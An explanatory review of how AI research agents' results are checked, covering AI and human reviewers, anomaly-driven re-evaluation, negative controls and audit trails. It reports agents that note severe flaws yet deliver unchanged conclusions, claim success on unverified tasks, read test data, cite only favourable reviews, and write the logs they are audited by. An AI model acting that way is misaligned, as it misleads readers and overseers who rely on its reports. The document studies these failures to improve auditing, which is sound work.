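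They objected mainly to the step from evidence to conclusion. For the second paper, the agent had tested several signals from inside a model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who had worked on the original paper, called this "a huge leap". The agent might have tried the wrong signals or tested them on too little data. Nguyen had spent months on the same question and was well placed to think of such alternatives.

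However, the AI reviews had included many of the same criticisms. The agents could get reviews from a separate copy of the model that saw only the finished paper, and from three outside reviewing tools. The separate copy's last review of the second paper contained an objection close to Nguyen's, that negative results from six hand-designed statistics do not rule out an advantage. For the personas paper, the human expert's review and the AI review both criticized the agent because it appeared to have hand-picked the traits it studied, and both questioned one of its measures.

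The main difference was how much weight the objections received. The AI reviews listed the fatal problems among many small ones, and the agents treated them all as similarly important. The agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims, which reflects a wider problem: agents learn of a flaw and leave it in place. They also gave too much weight to the most favourable reviewer. One of the outside tools had recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports, although their own reviewer had never recommended acceptance.

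The study doesn't show whether the stricter AI reviewers can recognise bad research, because both papers were bad. As Kirgis and colleagues point out, a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as good. A rejection is evidence of a flaw only if sound papers are rejected less often, and the study included no sound papers for comparison. The same limitation applies to the human reviewers, who also knew that an agent had written the papers, had already chosen their own approach to the question, and were co-authors of the evaluation. Their detailed criticisms are more convincing than their scores, because other experts can check the criticisms against the evidence.

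### Fresh context and shared blind spots

A model that reviews its own work in the same conversation has already read the reasoning that led to the result, which may make it more likely to accept the conclusion. Several systems therefore use a reviewer with fresh context. One is EvoMap's AutoResearch, which is a different system from Karpathy's *autoresearch*. According to *AutoResearch* (2026), the critic receives the hypothesis, plan, experimental files and success criteria, but not the reasoning of the agent that did the work. It must then judge from the record whether the result is valid.

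In one test, the system had to multiply two large matrices within 200 milliseconds, with tight limits on numerical error and variation between ten trials. Its first attempt met the limits on speed and error, but the timings varied too much. The system rejected the result, investigated, and found that it had measured the processor time used by several threads instead of elapsed time. After the correction, the multiplication took a steady 3.4 milliseconds.

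In this example, review rejected an attractive number, but the fresh context may not be the reason. The warning came from a numerical limit set before the experiment, and an agent that had seen all the earlier reasoning could have applied the same limit. EvoMap also reports 4 confirmed problems in this test, compared with 5 to 8 for four other systems, but it ran the comparison itself.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested the effect of fresh context more directly. Claude Opus 4.6 had written 30 pieces of work (code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. The same model reviewed each piece either in the original conversation or in a new one, and three models from other companies reviewed the pieces too. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of planted errors a reviewer found with the share of its complaints that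 matched a planted error.

Starting a new conversation raised F1 only from 27.1% to 28.6%, a difference that chance could explain. The comparison is also partly confounded, because reviewers in the new conversation did not see the original request. Song excluded one of the three rounds of same-conversation reviews because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the files. The remaining same-model records contain no raw model output, which further weakens the evidence.

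Fresh context removes the earlier reasoning, but a model that tends to overlook a certain kind of error when it writes may also overlook it when it reviews. This is the main objection to having models from one family check each other's work, and the earlier calculation can show its effect. Suppose a result has a 30% chance of being a leak, and a reviewer approves 90% of real effects and 50% of leaks. One approval lowers the chance of a leak to about 19%. A second lowers it to about 12% if the two reviewers make their errors independently. If the second reviewer always agrees with the first, the chance stays at about 19%, however many such reviewers are added.

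Song's results give some support to mixing models. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the 150 planted errors (about 64), while one review by that model and one by a model from another company found 56.7% (about 85). Reviews by different models also overlapped less. Both reviews found 37% to 46% of the errors that at least one of them found, compared with 52% when both came from the same model.

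The gain may come partly from using a stronger reviewer. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the most capable outside model in the study. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, scored no higher than the model reviewing its own work, so choosing a reviewer from a different developer is not enough by itself. Even the mixed pair missed 43% of the planted errors.

Models from different companies also make some of the same mistakes. Song cites Kim and colleagues (2025), who analysed more than 350 language models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Using a mix of models as reviewers could therefore become less useful as models improve, although answers to multiple-choice questions may be a poor guide to errors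 in reviewing research.

A model may also grade work from its own family more leniently. GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 disagreed on 438 individual items in the 30 Into the Unknown papers that both graded. *Beyond fabrication* did not check which model was right, so the regrading could not show whether either favoured its own family.

None of these studies planted a wrong causal explanation in a research paper to see whether reviewers would accept it. The errors in Song's study were mostly simpler, such as false facts, inconsistencies and missing functions. The closest comparison is Luo and colleagues' test on research projects with planted leaks, where a model that read only the paper did no better than guessing. If a reader had put the chance of a leak at 30% before such a model approved the paper, the estimate should therefore stay at about 30% afterward.

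## Anomalies and the decision to re-evaluate

If a reviewer's approval doesn't change the chance of a leak, only a further test can, and somebody has to decide to run it. Re-evaluation is a new test of a result, designed to distinguish a real effect from an error in the pipeline. The usual reason to re-evaluate is an anomaly, such as the jump from 79% to 97% on the symbol task. The agent has to notice the anomaly, judge that it could change the conclusion, and then run the test or withdraw the claim.

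Each of these steps can fail on its own, and the losses multiply. Suppose an agent notices 80% of serious anomalies, recognises 80% of those as serious, and acts on 20% of the ones it recognises. It then resolves about 13% of all serious anomalies (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2). Noticing every anomaly would raise that only to 16%, while acting on 40% of those it recognises would raise it to about 26%. These numbers are invented, but evidence suggests that real agents often fail to act on problems they have found.

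### Anomalies that agents miss

An agent can't notice that a result is odd unless it has some idea of what a normal result looks like. *Agon* (2026), a description of an automated research system, reports that a trained robot policy never touched its target object in 1,280 episodes. Every episode had a normal completion status, and the system detected no problem. In other robotics experiments, videos showed grippers closing on empty air, but the agent still reported the runs as valid.

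Sometimes the agent never sees the evidence of a fault. An engineer writing for O'Reilly, a technology publisher, left an agent running overnight in a loop based on Karpathy's *autoresearch*. A linter, a program that tidies code, changed one learning rate from 0.5 to 0.3 every time the agent saved its file. The agent checked the saved changes but not the file that ran, and the results looked plausible. The engineer read the logs only after experiments 30 to 38 had brought no improvement. By then the fault had wasted about four hours of computing. A three-line check of the file before each experiment would have caught it.

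*InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) tested directly whether agents notice false results. Cui turned 30 neuroscience papers into an interactive exercise in which an agent proposes studies, receives their outcomes, and decides whether to repeat a study, move on or draw a conclusion. Cui planted some false results that contradicted the paper's findings, and counted one as spotted if the agent immediately asked to repeat the study. When shown the false results in isolation and asked whether each was valid, many models were right only about half the time. During the exercise, the share they spotted could be even lower.

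Cui concludes that long tasks erode critical judgement, but the two figures are hard to compare. A model that guesses will get half of the isolated questions right, whereas in the exercise it has to request a repeat unprompted. The models also requested far fewer repeats for genuine results than for false ones. If a model asked to repeat 30% of false results and 2% of genuine ones, its requests would be much more informative than guesses, even though it missed most of the false results. The models, all from 2025, may have been able to tell false results from genuine ones but had a high threshold for requesting a repeat.

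### Anomalies explained away

An agent in AutoResearchEval simulated how a battery's voltage changes as the battery ages. It calculated that a loss of material from the negative electrode would be detectable only once the loss reached an impossible 122%. The result also contradicted a published paper in which the diagnosis had worked. The agent noticed the contradiction but presented it as a critical finding against the paper. Fei and colleagues traced the number to a tenfold unit error. Without the error, the detection limit would have been about 12%.

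Another agent rebuilt a method for reading the body clock from gene activity and tested it on artificial data. The method predicted about 11.5 hours for every sample and was right 16.7% of the time, the same as chance. A program that gives the same answer to every input is probably broken, but the agent concluded that the method relies on special features of real biological data.

This kind of judgement is difficult because some anomalies are discoveries. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends keeping a register of unexplained observations and deleting an outlier only for a stated scientific reason, since it may be the first sign of a new phenomenon. But an agent can rule out explanations that are quick to check before it decides whether an anomaly is an error or a discovery. Checking the units in the battery model would have taken little time, and would have been just as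 useful if the published paper had been wrong.

### Flaws recorded but not fixed

In 660 of the 800 AutoResearchEval runs (82.5%), the agent identified a severe flaw in its own work but delivered its conclusion without revising it. This was the most common of the 45 failure patterns. Agents missed a fatal flaw during their final check in 62.8% of runs, and accepted tool outputs or intermediate results without questioning them in 39.4%. A run can show all three patterns, since an agent may identify one flaw and miss another.

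One agent compared methods for forecasting a building's heating and cooling load. Much of its work was careful. It used a real dataset, split the data by date, and scaled them using only the training period. It then reported that a simple, interpretable model had 22.4% lower error than an LSTM, a type of neural network. But the LSTM had an R² of 0.076, so it was barely better than always predicting the average load. The agent itself noted that such networks typically score above 0.6.

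Reviewing its own paper, the agent wrote that the baseline was almost certainly broken and that "the headline finding is therefore uninterpretable". It could have retrained the LSTM or added a baseline that repeats the last observed load, but it did neither and left the 22.4% figure at the start of the abstract.

The flaw could easily have reversed the conclusion. If the 22.4% refers to root-mean-square error, the simple model's R² would be about 0.44, and a working LSTM with an R² of 0.6 would have beaten it.

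The 82.5% figure probably overstates how often agents ignore a decisive flaw. The agents had to review their own reports and fill in a field for the weakest point, so they had to write some criticism even if they found nothing serious. Fei and colleagues are also less certain of their labels for this group of failures, because experts found them harder to agree on. Even so, the building-load case shows that an agent can judge its own work correctly and still not change its conclusion.

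Controlled tests have found the same behaviour. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) gave agents data-analysis tasks after removing or reversing the evidence for the correct answer. With the evidence removed, Claude agents still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit. In some of these runs, an agent reported that the data did not support an answer but gave the original answer anyway. With the evidence reversed, 61% of runs followed the new evidence and 30% kept the original answer. An agent that has to answer may reasonably fall back on what it already knows, but readers will take its answer as a finding from the data.

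*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) describes an agent that had to identify a molecule from its spectrum. The agent proposed a structure that should have produced a signal from six hydrogen atoms, but the measured signal came from three. It noted the discrepancy but still submitted the structure.

One possible reason is that nothing in the agent's routine requires it to update its beliefs. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent that planned its own research spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on belief updates. The paper proposes a protocol that requires the agent to link every change of belief to specific evidence.

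Another remedy is to stop treating disclosure of a problem as a solution to it. *RIDAR* (2026), a system that looks for integrity problems in agents' records, clears a concern if the output presents the claim as an inference, or if the agent later corrects the problem or stops because it has recognised it. Admitting the problem is not enough, so the building-load agent's admission would not have cleared the concern.

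Software outside the agent can enforce such a rule by refusing a report until the result or the claim changes. Fei and colleagues suggest this but did not test it. Ding and colleagues cite a study in which an agent claimed success on all eight of its tasks when none had been verified. With outside checks, its claims matched the verified results. Eight tasks is a small sample, though. Such a check also needs a condition that software can easily test, such as whether a paper's baseline has an R² below 0.1, and an implausible explanation is hard for software to recognise.

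### Two anomalies that were worth pursuing

In *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, Lee (2026) built an agent that answers business questions from a database. Some test questions were ambiguous, and the correct response to those was to ask for clarification. To check the answer key, Lee graded 50 tasks a second time without looking at the first grades. The two gradings differed on four tasks, all from one family of ambiguous questions.

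While investigating these disagreements, Lee found five odd phrases in the agent's handwritten list of synonyms. The phrases matched all 16 ambiguous questions in the 80-task test, and no other test questions. They didn't appear in the development or validation questions or in the definitions of business terms, so they could only have come from the test set.

Lee deleted the phrases before running the test and predicted in writing that the score would be lower than on the validation set. The agent got four of the 16 ambiguous tasks right, and 43 of the 80 tasks overall (54%). If the phrases had let it solve the other 12, it would have scored 69%. But the test set was still contaminated, because Lee had designed other parts of the agent after seeing test content. The paper therefore describes the result as a single evaluation with disclosed prior exposure.

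In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, Otterson (2026) investigated an anomaly that affected only one side of a comparison. One model wrote tests for a program containing planted bugs, then a critic model wrote more tests to catch the bugs that the first tests missed. The first model was always Claude Sonnet 5, and the critic was either the same model or OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra.

The first analysis found 217 bugs that were caught only with the OpenAI critic, and none that were caught only with the Claude critic. If the two critics were equally good, and each bug were independent of the others, the probability of so one-sided a result would be

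2 × 0.5²¹⁷ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶

The experiment's software cut off Claude's replies at 16,000 tokens but set no limit for the OpenAI model. The Claude critic wrote longer replies, and the software rejected the truncated ones with notes that seemed to describe other problems. Nothing crashed, so the fault passed every automatic check. A sceptical reviewer found it only after the analysis was finished, by asking why those particular rounds had failed.

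Otterson raised the limit, made the software report truncated replies, and reran the affected parts. On one program, the OpenAI critic's lead of 32 bugs disappeared. The other 185 came from a program whose rerun kept failing for technical reasons, so Otterson excluded it. Most of the original effect therefore lost its support without being retested. The corrected comparison was five bugs to none, with p = 2 × 0.5⁵ = 0.0625.

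A second experiment, in which both critics started from identical tests, suggests that the OpenAI critic may have a real but smaller advantage. On average it caught 18 percentage points more of the remaining bugs, with a 95% interval from 4 to 35. But 39 of its 66 extra bugs came from one run in which the Claude critic had one reply rejected for its format and another truncated at the new limit, though this time the software recorded the truncation.

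### Triggers and the tests they call for

Agents and researchers can decide in advance which anomalies will trigger a re-evaluation. The table gives some candidates and a first test for each.

| Trigger | Possible errors | First test |
|---|---|---|
| Score above a known ceiling | Leaked answers, or the wrong test data | Rebuild the test set from the original files and score the saved model again |
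| Sudden jump after a small change | Leak, scoring bug or lucky seed | Undo only that change, then score both versions on fresh rows |
| Validation score far above test score | Overused validation data, or sets that differ | Draw fresh splits and repeat the whole procedure |
| Good result with only one seed | Luck in training | Retrain with a number of seeds fixed in advance and report them all |
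| Unexplained second execution | Post-hoc selection, or a hidden fault | List what changed between the two and vary each item separately |
| Effect in a negative control | Leak or bias in the pipeline | Remove processing steps one at a time until the effect disappears |
| Identical scores for two systems | The same outputs scored twice | Compare the individual predictions |

The last trigger comes from Reiter's *Do a sanity check on your experiments*, which describes a case where identical scores led to the discovery of a bug in how the systems' outputs were prepared. Reiter also recommends suspecting any result that seems too good, such as a simple model's 100% accuracy on a difficult task. The label-noise ceiling in Luo and colleagues' study gives an exact threshold for "too good", but most real datasets have no known ceiling.

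The second-execution trigger would have applied to the engineer's dropped benchmark run. A useful test would have been to run the new seed on the old machine and the old seed on the new machine.

A trigger for re-evaluation has to allow for ordinary luck. Picking the best of 100 equally good models on the symbol task produces a gap of about 1.4 points by chance. A gap of five points would be far outside the usual range. An agent that raised an alarm at every one-point gap would spend much of its time investigating normal selection effects.

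A **shuffled-label test** randomly reassigns the labels before the pipeline runs, so that the inputs no longer predict them. On a balanced yes-or-no task, accuracy should then fall to about 50%. Suppose the loading script copies 3,000 of the 10,000 test rows into the training set, as in the earlier example. A model that memorises those rows will get all 3,000 right and about half of the remaining 7,000. Its accuracy will be about 65% instead of 50%, which exposes the error.

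The shuffling test misses some kinds of leakage. If the original file already contains duplicates, shuffling will often give two copies of a row different labels, so memorising one no longer helps with the other. The test then misses the leak, which still affects results on the real labels. Shuffling also can't expose an illegitimate feature, such as a column that records whether a patient takes hypertension drugs, because it breaks the link between that column and the diagnosis.

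Splitting the data again shows whether a good score depended on one lucky split. The agent has to repeat every step that uses the data for each new split. New random splits will not expose a leak that affects all of them, so the agent may also need to split by person or by date.

In an **ablation**, the agent removes one component and measures how the gain changes. In the symbol task, it could restore the old learning rate and leave the other code unchanged. If accuracy stays at 97%, something else caused the jump. If accuracy falls to 79%, the learning rate matters in this pipeline, but the gain could still come from a leak that only helps when the model trains faster and memorises more rows.

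In an **independent reproduction**, another person or agent writes new code from the description of the method, as in the test with short prompts. This can reveal bugs that rerunning the original code would repeat. It also takes the most work of the four tests, and a failure can be hard to interpret because the description may have left out an important detail. Ding and colleagues cite an attempt to replicate 18 published studies involving language models, in which none of the studies whose code could be run fully reproduced.

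Negative controls also need checking, because some cannot fail. In AutoResearchEval, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 simulated how strongly a molecule favours one of two mirror-image forms. It found a difference of 2.0 kcal/mol in the main experiment and exactly 0.0 in the control. But the control used identical sets of positions for both forms, so it would have given zero whatever errors the method contained. In its review, the agent pointed this out and noted that one random seed had given an effect in the wrong direction. It still reported the contrast as robust, and an automated grader gave it full marks.

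### Sanity checks for agentic data science

In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) turned the negative control into a routine check. They gave 11 datasets from published research to an agent running GPT-5.2-Codex. Each dataset came with a yes-or-no question, such as whether football players with darker skin receive more red cards. The agent analysed the data and answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes).

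For each dataset, the agent ran 100 analyses on the real data and 100 on a version with each column shuffled separately to remove any relationship between columns. Each analysis also included a change that should not affect the answer. For example, the researchers added irrelevant columns, replaced the column names, or told the agent that they expected a yes or a no.

The Yes check asks whether the average answer on the real data is reliably above 50. The Overlap check asks whether the agent answers differently when the data contain only noise. It uses

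overlap = ∫ min(f(x), g(x)) dx

where f and g are the smoothed distributions of answers on the real and shuffled data. The overlap is 0 if the distributions are completely separate and 1 if they are identical. Rewolinski and colleagues counted anything below 0.2 as a pass.

Five datasets passed both checks and five failed both. The remaining dataset, about California schools, passed the Yes check but failed the Overlap check. Its average answer was 55.8, slightly higher than the 53.5 for a dataset on mortgage lending that passed both. But the overlap was 0.280 for the schools data and 0.102 for the mortgage data, so the agent's yes on schools was harder to distinguish from its response to noise. The overlap cutoff is partly arbitrary, and the schools dataset would have passed at 0.3.

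Rewolinski and colleagues conclude that a positive answer was not well supported for six of the 11 datasets, although a single run could produce one for any of them. For five of those six, the agent's average answer was below 50, so it usually said no. The main risk with these datasets is that a user runs the agent once and happens to get a yes. Most classifications settled within five runs, but the three closest cases needed far more.

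Sometimes the agent gave a strong yes even on shuffled data. It had either misunderstood statistical significance or tried several tests and relied on the one with the lowest p-value. Asking a supervising agent how stable a conclusion was did not help much. It read each analysis and estimated how many of 100 similar analyses would give a more positive answer. Its estimates correlated with the actual results at 0.34 on real data and only 0.18 on shuffled data.

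People also disagree about such questions, so some of the instability comes from the question rather than the agent. Of 29 human analyses of the red-card data, 76% answered yes, compared with 86% of the agent's analyses.

The two checks can't show that a conclusion is true. A stable correlation with a misleading cause would pass both, and so would a very small effect in a large dataset. When Rewolinski and colleagues replaced the pure noise with data in which the inputs explained 1% of the variation, the red-card and mortgage datasets no longer passed. The study mainly tested one agent, which may have seen the published datasets in training.

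### Checking only disappointing results

Researchers and agents tend to look for bugs when a result is bad. The engineer with the linter problem read the logs because the scores had stopped improving. If the altered learning rate had raised the scores, the engineer would have had no obvious reason to look.

Suppose an agent runs 1,000 experiments on methods that have no true effect, and noise moves each measured gain up or down by about one point. In 100 of the experiments, an error adds five points. Other errors lowered scores, but the agent investigated every bad result and fixed all of those errors, so the remaining 900 experiments are sound.

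The agent then reports every gain above three points. Inflated results average five points, so they pass unless noise lowers them by more than two, and about 97.7 of the 100 do. A sound result passes only if noise raises it by more than three points, which happens about 0.135% of the time, or about 1.2 times in 900. The agent therefore reports about 99 gains, and about 98 of them are errors.

The agent was still right to fix the errors that lowered scores. But because it fixed only those errors, the average measured gain across all 1,000 experiments is half a point, even though no method works. If the pipeline had started with equal numbers of errors that raised and lowered scores, and the agent had fixed none of them, the average would have been about zero. Debugging only bad results can therefore make individual experiments more reliable on average while biasing the whole set upwards.

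Errors make up a smaller share of the reported gains if some methods work. If 50 of the 900 sound experiments had a true effect of five points, about 49 of them would pass the threshold too. Errors would still account for about two thirds of the reported gains.

The remedy is to investigate surprisingly good results at least as carefully as bad ones. In the original example, checking the 99 highest results would find about 98 of the 100 remaining errors with a tenth of the work of checking everything. Lee found and fixed both the leaked phrases that would have helped the new agent and an error that had handicapped a competing system. One of the competitor's worked examples had silently gone missing, so its instructions included no example of declining to answer a question.

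*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that agents built to pursue a single objective are likely to discard anomalous results rather than learn from them. If so, such an agent has a reason to investigate a low score but not a high one, unless its instructions or the surrounding software require it to.

### False alarms, cost and the search for a better score

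A more sensitive trigger finds more errors but also raises more false alarms. If the agent in the example checked every gain above two points instead of three, it would catch about two more of the 100 errors but have to investigate about 19 more sound results. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much effort the checks take and how much harm an undetected error would do. A gain that will direct a month's work justifies more checking than one the agent will soon replace.

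Quick checks should usually come first. Reiter estimates that an hour or two spent looking through some data, model outputs and evaluation results will reveal many problems. When Reiter and colleagues tried to reproduce experiments from five papers, they found bugs, reporting errors or similar problems in every one. By contrast, the full version of Rewolinski and colleagues' check takes 200 agent runs for each dataset. A sensible order is to read samples, rescore the saved model on fresh data, retrain it, and only then attempt an independent reproduction.

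Re-evaluation can become a search for a good score. Suppose a method has no effect and the noise is again one point. A single run has a 2.3% chance of showing a gain above two points. If the agent can repeat disappointing runs, up to five runs in total, the chance that at least one shows such a gain rises to about 11%. Each rerun may have a reasonable excuse, such as a busy machine or an odd seed, so the reruns can look like careful checking.

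Rules fixed in advance can prevent this. In Otterson's second experiment, a set of starting tests could be rejected only for failing a validity check, regardless of how many bugs it caught. A run that crashed could be repeated once, and if the repeat also failed, the run counted as missing. Valid runs could not be repeated. These rules let the researcher repair a fault but not replace a valid result because it was disappointing.

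İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, set similar limits in a study of how small models repair faulty code. An unexpected effect from an earlier stage could go forward to a confirmation test only once. The test used new random seeds and excluded the earlier outputs, because averaging them in would carry over some of the luck that made the effect look large enough to test. If a later audit found a problem, the original verdict stayed on record and the correction appeared separately.

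Rerunning a method with new seeds on the same tasks can show whether its result depended on lucky seeds, but not whether the tasks happened to suit it. If they did, the method will do well on them again. İşcan therefore does not describe the confirmation as a replication on independent tasks.

The supply of unused test data also limits re-evaluation. Lee's agent had an optional routing step that declined uncertain questions or passed them to a larger model. The step improved the validation score, but on the test set the agent scored 53.7% with it and 56.2% without it. The step's confidence threshold may have been badly set. Changing the threshold and running the test again would have turned the test set into another validation set, so Lee reported the lower score and left open whether the threshold was to blame.

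## Audit trails and what auditors can find with them

Lee reported the lower score and did not run the final test again. Readers have to take that on trust unless they can check it against an audit trail that includes every use of the test set. An audit trail is a record of data access, code, attempts, results and decisions, detailed enough for an outsider to reconstruct how the researchers or agents reached a claim.

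### What a useful trail contains

Each item in a trail helps to expose particular failures.

| Item | What to record | Failures it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Data split | The script, the rows in each set, and when the agent fixed them | Rows in both sets, oversampling before the split, a split chosen for its score |
| Held-out data | Every read and every scoring request | Leakage, adaptive reuse |
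| Attempts | Every run and its score, including abandoned runs | Post-hoc selection |
| Code | The exact version behind each result | Stored answers, methods that the code does not implement |
| Seeds, software and model versions | The values used in each run | Lucky seeds, results that nobody can reproduce |
| Plan | The original plan and each change, with its time and reason | Metrics or datasets chosen after seeing results |
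| Anomalies | The odd result, the tests that followed and their outcome | Flaws explained away or left in place |

The time a record was made matters as much as its contents. A plan that names one metric is evidence against post-hoc selection only if the agent filed it before the first experiment. Ding and colleagues also require a trace of a run to include at least the seed, prompts, tool calls, model and outputs, so a screenshot or a selected piece of transcript is not enough.

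*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a research agent that keeps most of these records. It saves its plans under version control before the experiments that use them, logs every call to a language model, and lists each claim with its evidence and a note on whether the claim is exploratory. One command regenerates all the reported numbers, tables and figures without calling an AI model.

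The list of claims supplies information that ordinary logs lack. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) points out that standard experiment-tracking tools record what a system ran but do not link each claim to its evidence. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) similarly argues that run logs should not be the only audit trail that accompanies a result. Without links between claims and evidence, an auditor has to guess which of several thousand logged numbers a sentence in the paper refers to.

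### Tracing one number back to its run

Suppose a paper on the symbol task reports that a new method labels 81.0% of the 10,000 test rows correctly. With a full trail, an auditor could check the number in four steps:

1. The paper links 81.0% to an entry in a results file. The entry is the new method's test accuracy, so the agent has not confused it with a baseline or a validation score.
2. The entry names run 57, its seed and its code version. The auditor reads that version and finds that it implements the method in the paper.
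3. Run 57 used a split that the agent had fixed before run 1. No row is in both the training and test sets.
4. The record of held-out data lists 100 scoring requests on the test set, one from each of 100 runs. Run 57 had the highest score.

In the first three steps, the auditor finds nothing wrong, and rerunning the code would give 81.0% again. The fourth step shows that this score is no evidence that the new method is better than the others. As calculated earlier, the best of 100 equally good models with a true accuracy of 80% would score about 81.0% by luck alone. The auditor should ask for a score on fresh rows.

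Queen and colleagues found the test-data access mentioned earlier when an audit agent traced their research agent's stored predictions about protein variants to a download of the test data. They also found that a competing system, Kosmos, had fetched the benchmark's labels and scores from the internet, and they excluded Kosmos from that comparison.

### Many runs leave no adequate record

For Into the Unknown, Lee and colleagues told the agents in advance which records to submit, including a timestamped plan written before the evaluation runs, training logs for each seed, and a list of attempted work. The grader, GPT-6-Astra, found the required files or records inadequate in 128 of the 135 submissions. GPT-6-Astra was also one of the nine agents tested, and six of its own 15 papers had adequate records. Only one of the 120 papers from the other eight agents did.

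Some of the 128 may have had fairly good records, since one missing file was enough to fail. An agent can rerun a seed to produce a missing training log, but it can't honestly repair every gap later. For example, a plan written after the results can't show what the agent intended before it saw them.

Public research systems have a similar gap. Ding and colleagues read the papers on 24 of them and found that 83% had released code but only 38% had released seeds or execution traces. Of the 92 repositories that Shen and colleagues could not audit, three had no report, ten had no code, and 79 lacked a dataset or trained model.

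Missing software details are a problem for human researchers too. *K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which Samuel and Mietchen could install the listed software for 10,388 published biomedical notebooks. Only 1,203 of those notebooks ran without an error, and 879 gave the original result.

Whether a record gets written at all may depend on the software around the model. Brueckner and colleagues gave the same 20 research prompts to their own assistant, K-Dense BYOK, and to Anthropic's Claude Science, both running Claude Opus 4.8. K-Dense BYOK delivered a record of the software environment every time, and Claude Science never did. They ran and scored the comparison themselves. They acknowledge that Claude Science keeps this information inside the application, but a colleague who received only the delivered files would not have had it.

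### Luo and colleagues' audit experiment

The leakage check described earlier was one of four that Luo and colleagues ran, one for each type of failure they studied. Each check used 200 research projects, half of them flawed. The researchers planted the leakage and metric misuse by hand. The auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, received the task description and rules for detecting one failure, and had to answer yes or no.

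| Failure | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, logs and code added | Flawed projects flagged, logs and code added | Sound projects flagged, logs and code added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30% |

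Guessing would be right half the time, so the paper alone was almost useless. The 45.5% for leakage is not clearly worse than guessing, because a score on 200 projects has a standard error of about 3.5 points. With logs and code, leakage went from the hardest failure to detect to the easiest. This makes sense, because the line of code that mixes training and test rows seldom appears in a paper. With logs and code, the auditor also caught 67% of the projects with post-hoc selection, up from 32%, with almost no change in false alarms.

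The auditor received the logs and the code together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Its task was also easier than a real auditor's, because it was told which failure to look for. When Luo and colleagues planted a leak in the code, they changed the logs to match, so the auditor always had truthful records, which a real agent might not provide. However, the auditor was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, and a current one might do better with the same files.

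### Why most flagged papers may be sound

False alarms are a bigger problem for the four failures together than for leakage alone. If one paper in ten is flawed, the auditor would flag, out of 1,000 papers, about 78 of the 100 flawed ones and 270 of the 900 sound ones. The chance that a flagged paper is flawed is then

0.1 × 0.783 / (0.1 × 0.783 + 0.9 × 0.30) ≈ 0.22

A journal that rejected every flagged paper would reject more than three sound papers for each flawed one. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 30% to about 9% for half of the flagged papers to be flawed.

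Checking every paper for all four failures makes it more likely that a sound paper will be wrongly flagged. If the checks' errors are independent, a sound paper has only a 23% chance of passing all four (0.58 × 0.78 × 0.71 × 0.73).

The auditor could still save work by choosing which papers a person reads first. If people read only the papers it flagged, they would read 348 instead of 1,000 and miss 22 of the 100 flawed ones. An unflagged paper would have about a 3% chance of being flawed, down from 10%.

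These figures depend heavily on how common flaws are. If half of all papers were flawed, 72% of the papers the auditor flagged would be flawed, and so would 24% of those it passed. Papers that agents write without supervision may be closer to this second case, since 114 of the 135 in Into the Unknown failed the integrity check. However, that check covers failures other than Luo and colleagues' four.

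### Other evidence that records help

Fei and colleagues compared two automated judges with experts. The judge given only the transcript found 63.5% of the problems the experts identified, and 70.2% of the problems it reported matched theirs. The judge that was also given the code, logs, reports and data files found 80.7% of the experts' problems, and 85.4% of the problems it reported matched.

Simple agreement with the experts was 84.6% for the first judge and 92.1% for the second. Both sound high because most of the 45 failure patterns are absent from any given run, so even random labels with the same frequencies would agree about two thirds of the time. Kappa corrects for this:

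kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

This gives the values mentioned earlier, 0.53 with the transcript alone and 0.75 with all the files. Fei and colleagues conclude that access to the files is necessary in practice. That is plausible, but some of the improvement may come from the second judge's other advantages. It could run code, followed a detailed rubric, and had to redo reports that failed an automatic quality check.

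Queen and colleagues kept the auditor's setup the same and varied the records. They took 50 claims about classifying variable stars from the final report of their own system, DiscoveryAgent, and 50 from each of two other agents. They then altered 25 claims in each set to make the results look better. With DiscoveryAgent's records, an auditor running GPT-5.6-Sol identified the altered claims almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.965. With only the report, it scored 0.268, so it must have missed most of the altered claims. Flagging every claim would have scored 0.67.

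The same auditor did less well with the other two agents' records, partly because the evidence was hard to find. One altered report gave the coverage of a colour band as 58.7% instead of 44.3%, and only three of six audits caught it. The dataset summary omitted the true figure and only pointed to another file. Another report no longer included the warning that the agent had used the same validation set to choose a model and to give its final score. All three audits missed the omission because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments. Someone who reads a complete record one experiment at a time can therefore still miss adaptive reuse of a validation set.

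Queen and colleagues built the system that did best, so they had a stake in this result. The test measures only whether a report matches its records, so if DiscoveryAgent had made an error in the experiment and recorded it accurately, the auditor would have accepted the claim.

They also gave eight people an hour to find planted errors in a paper. Four had the paper and code, and the other four also had the full records and an audit agent to question. The first group reported 21 problems, one of which matched a planted error. The second group reported 33, of which 14 matched. The difference is large, but its size is very uncertain with four people in each group, and it could be due to the records, the audit agent or both. The audit agent also made mistakes. In one session, it reported a numerical error, then withdrew it when the reviewer pointed to a figure that explained the numbers.

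### When the agent writes its own log

The most obvious weakness of an audit trail is that the agent under audit may have written it. This matters even if the agent is not deceptive, because a trail built from summaries such as Claude Fable 5's faulty completion check in *Into the Unknown* would contain the same mistake.

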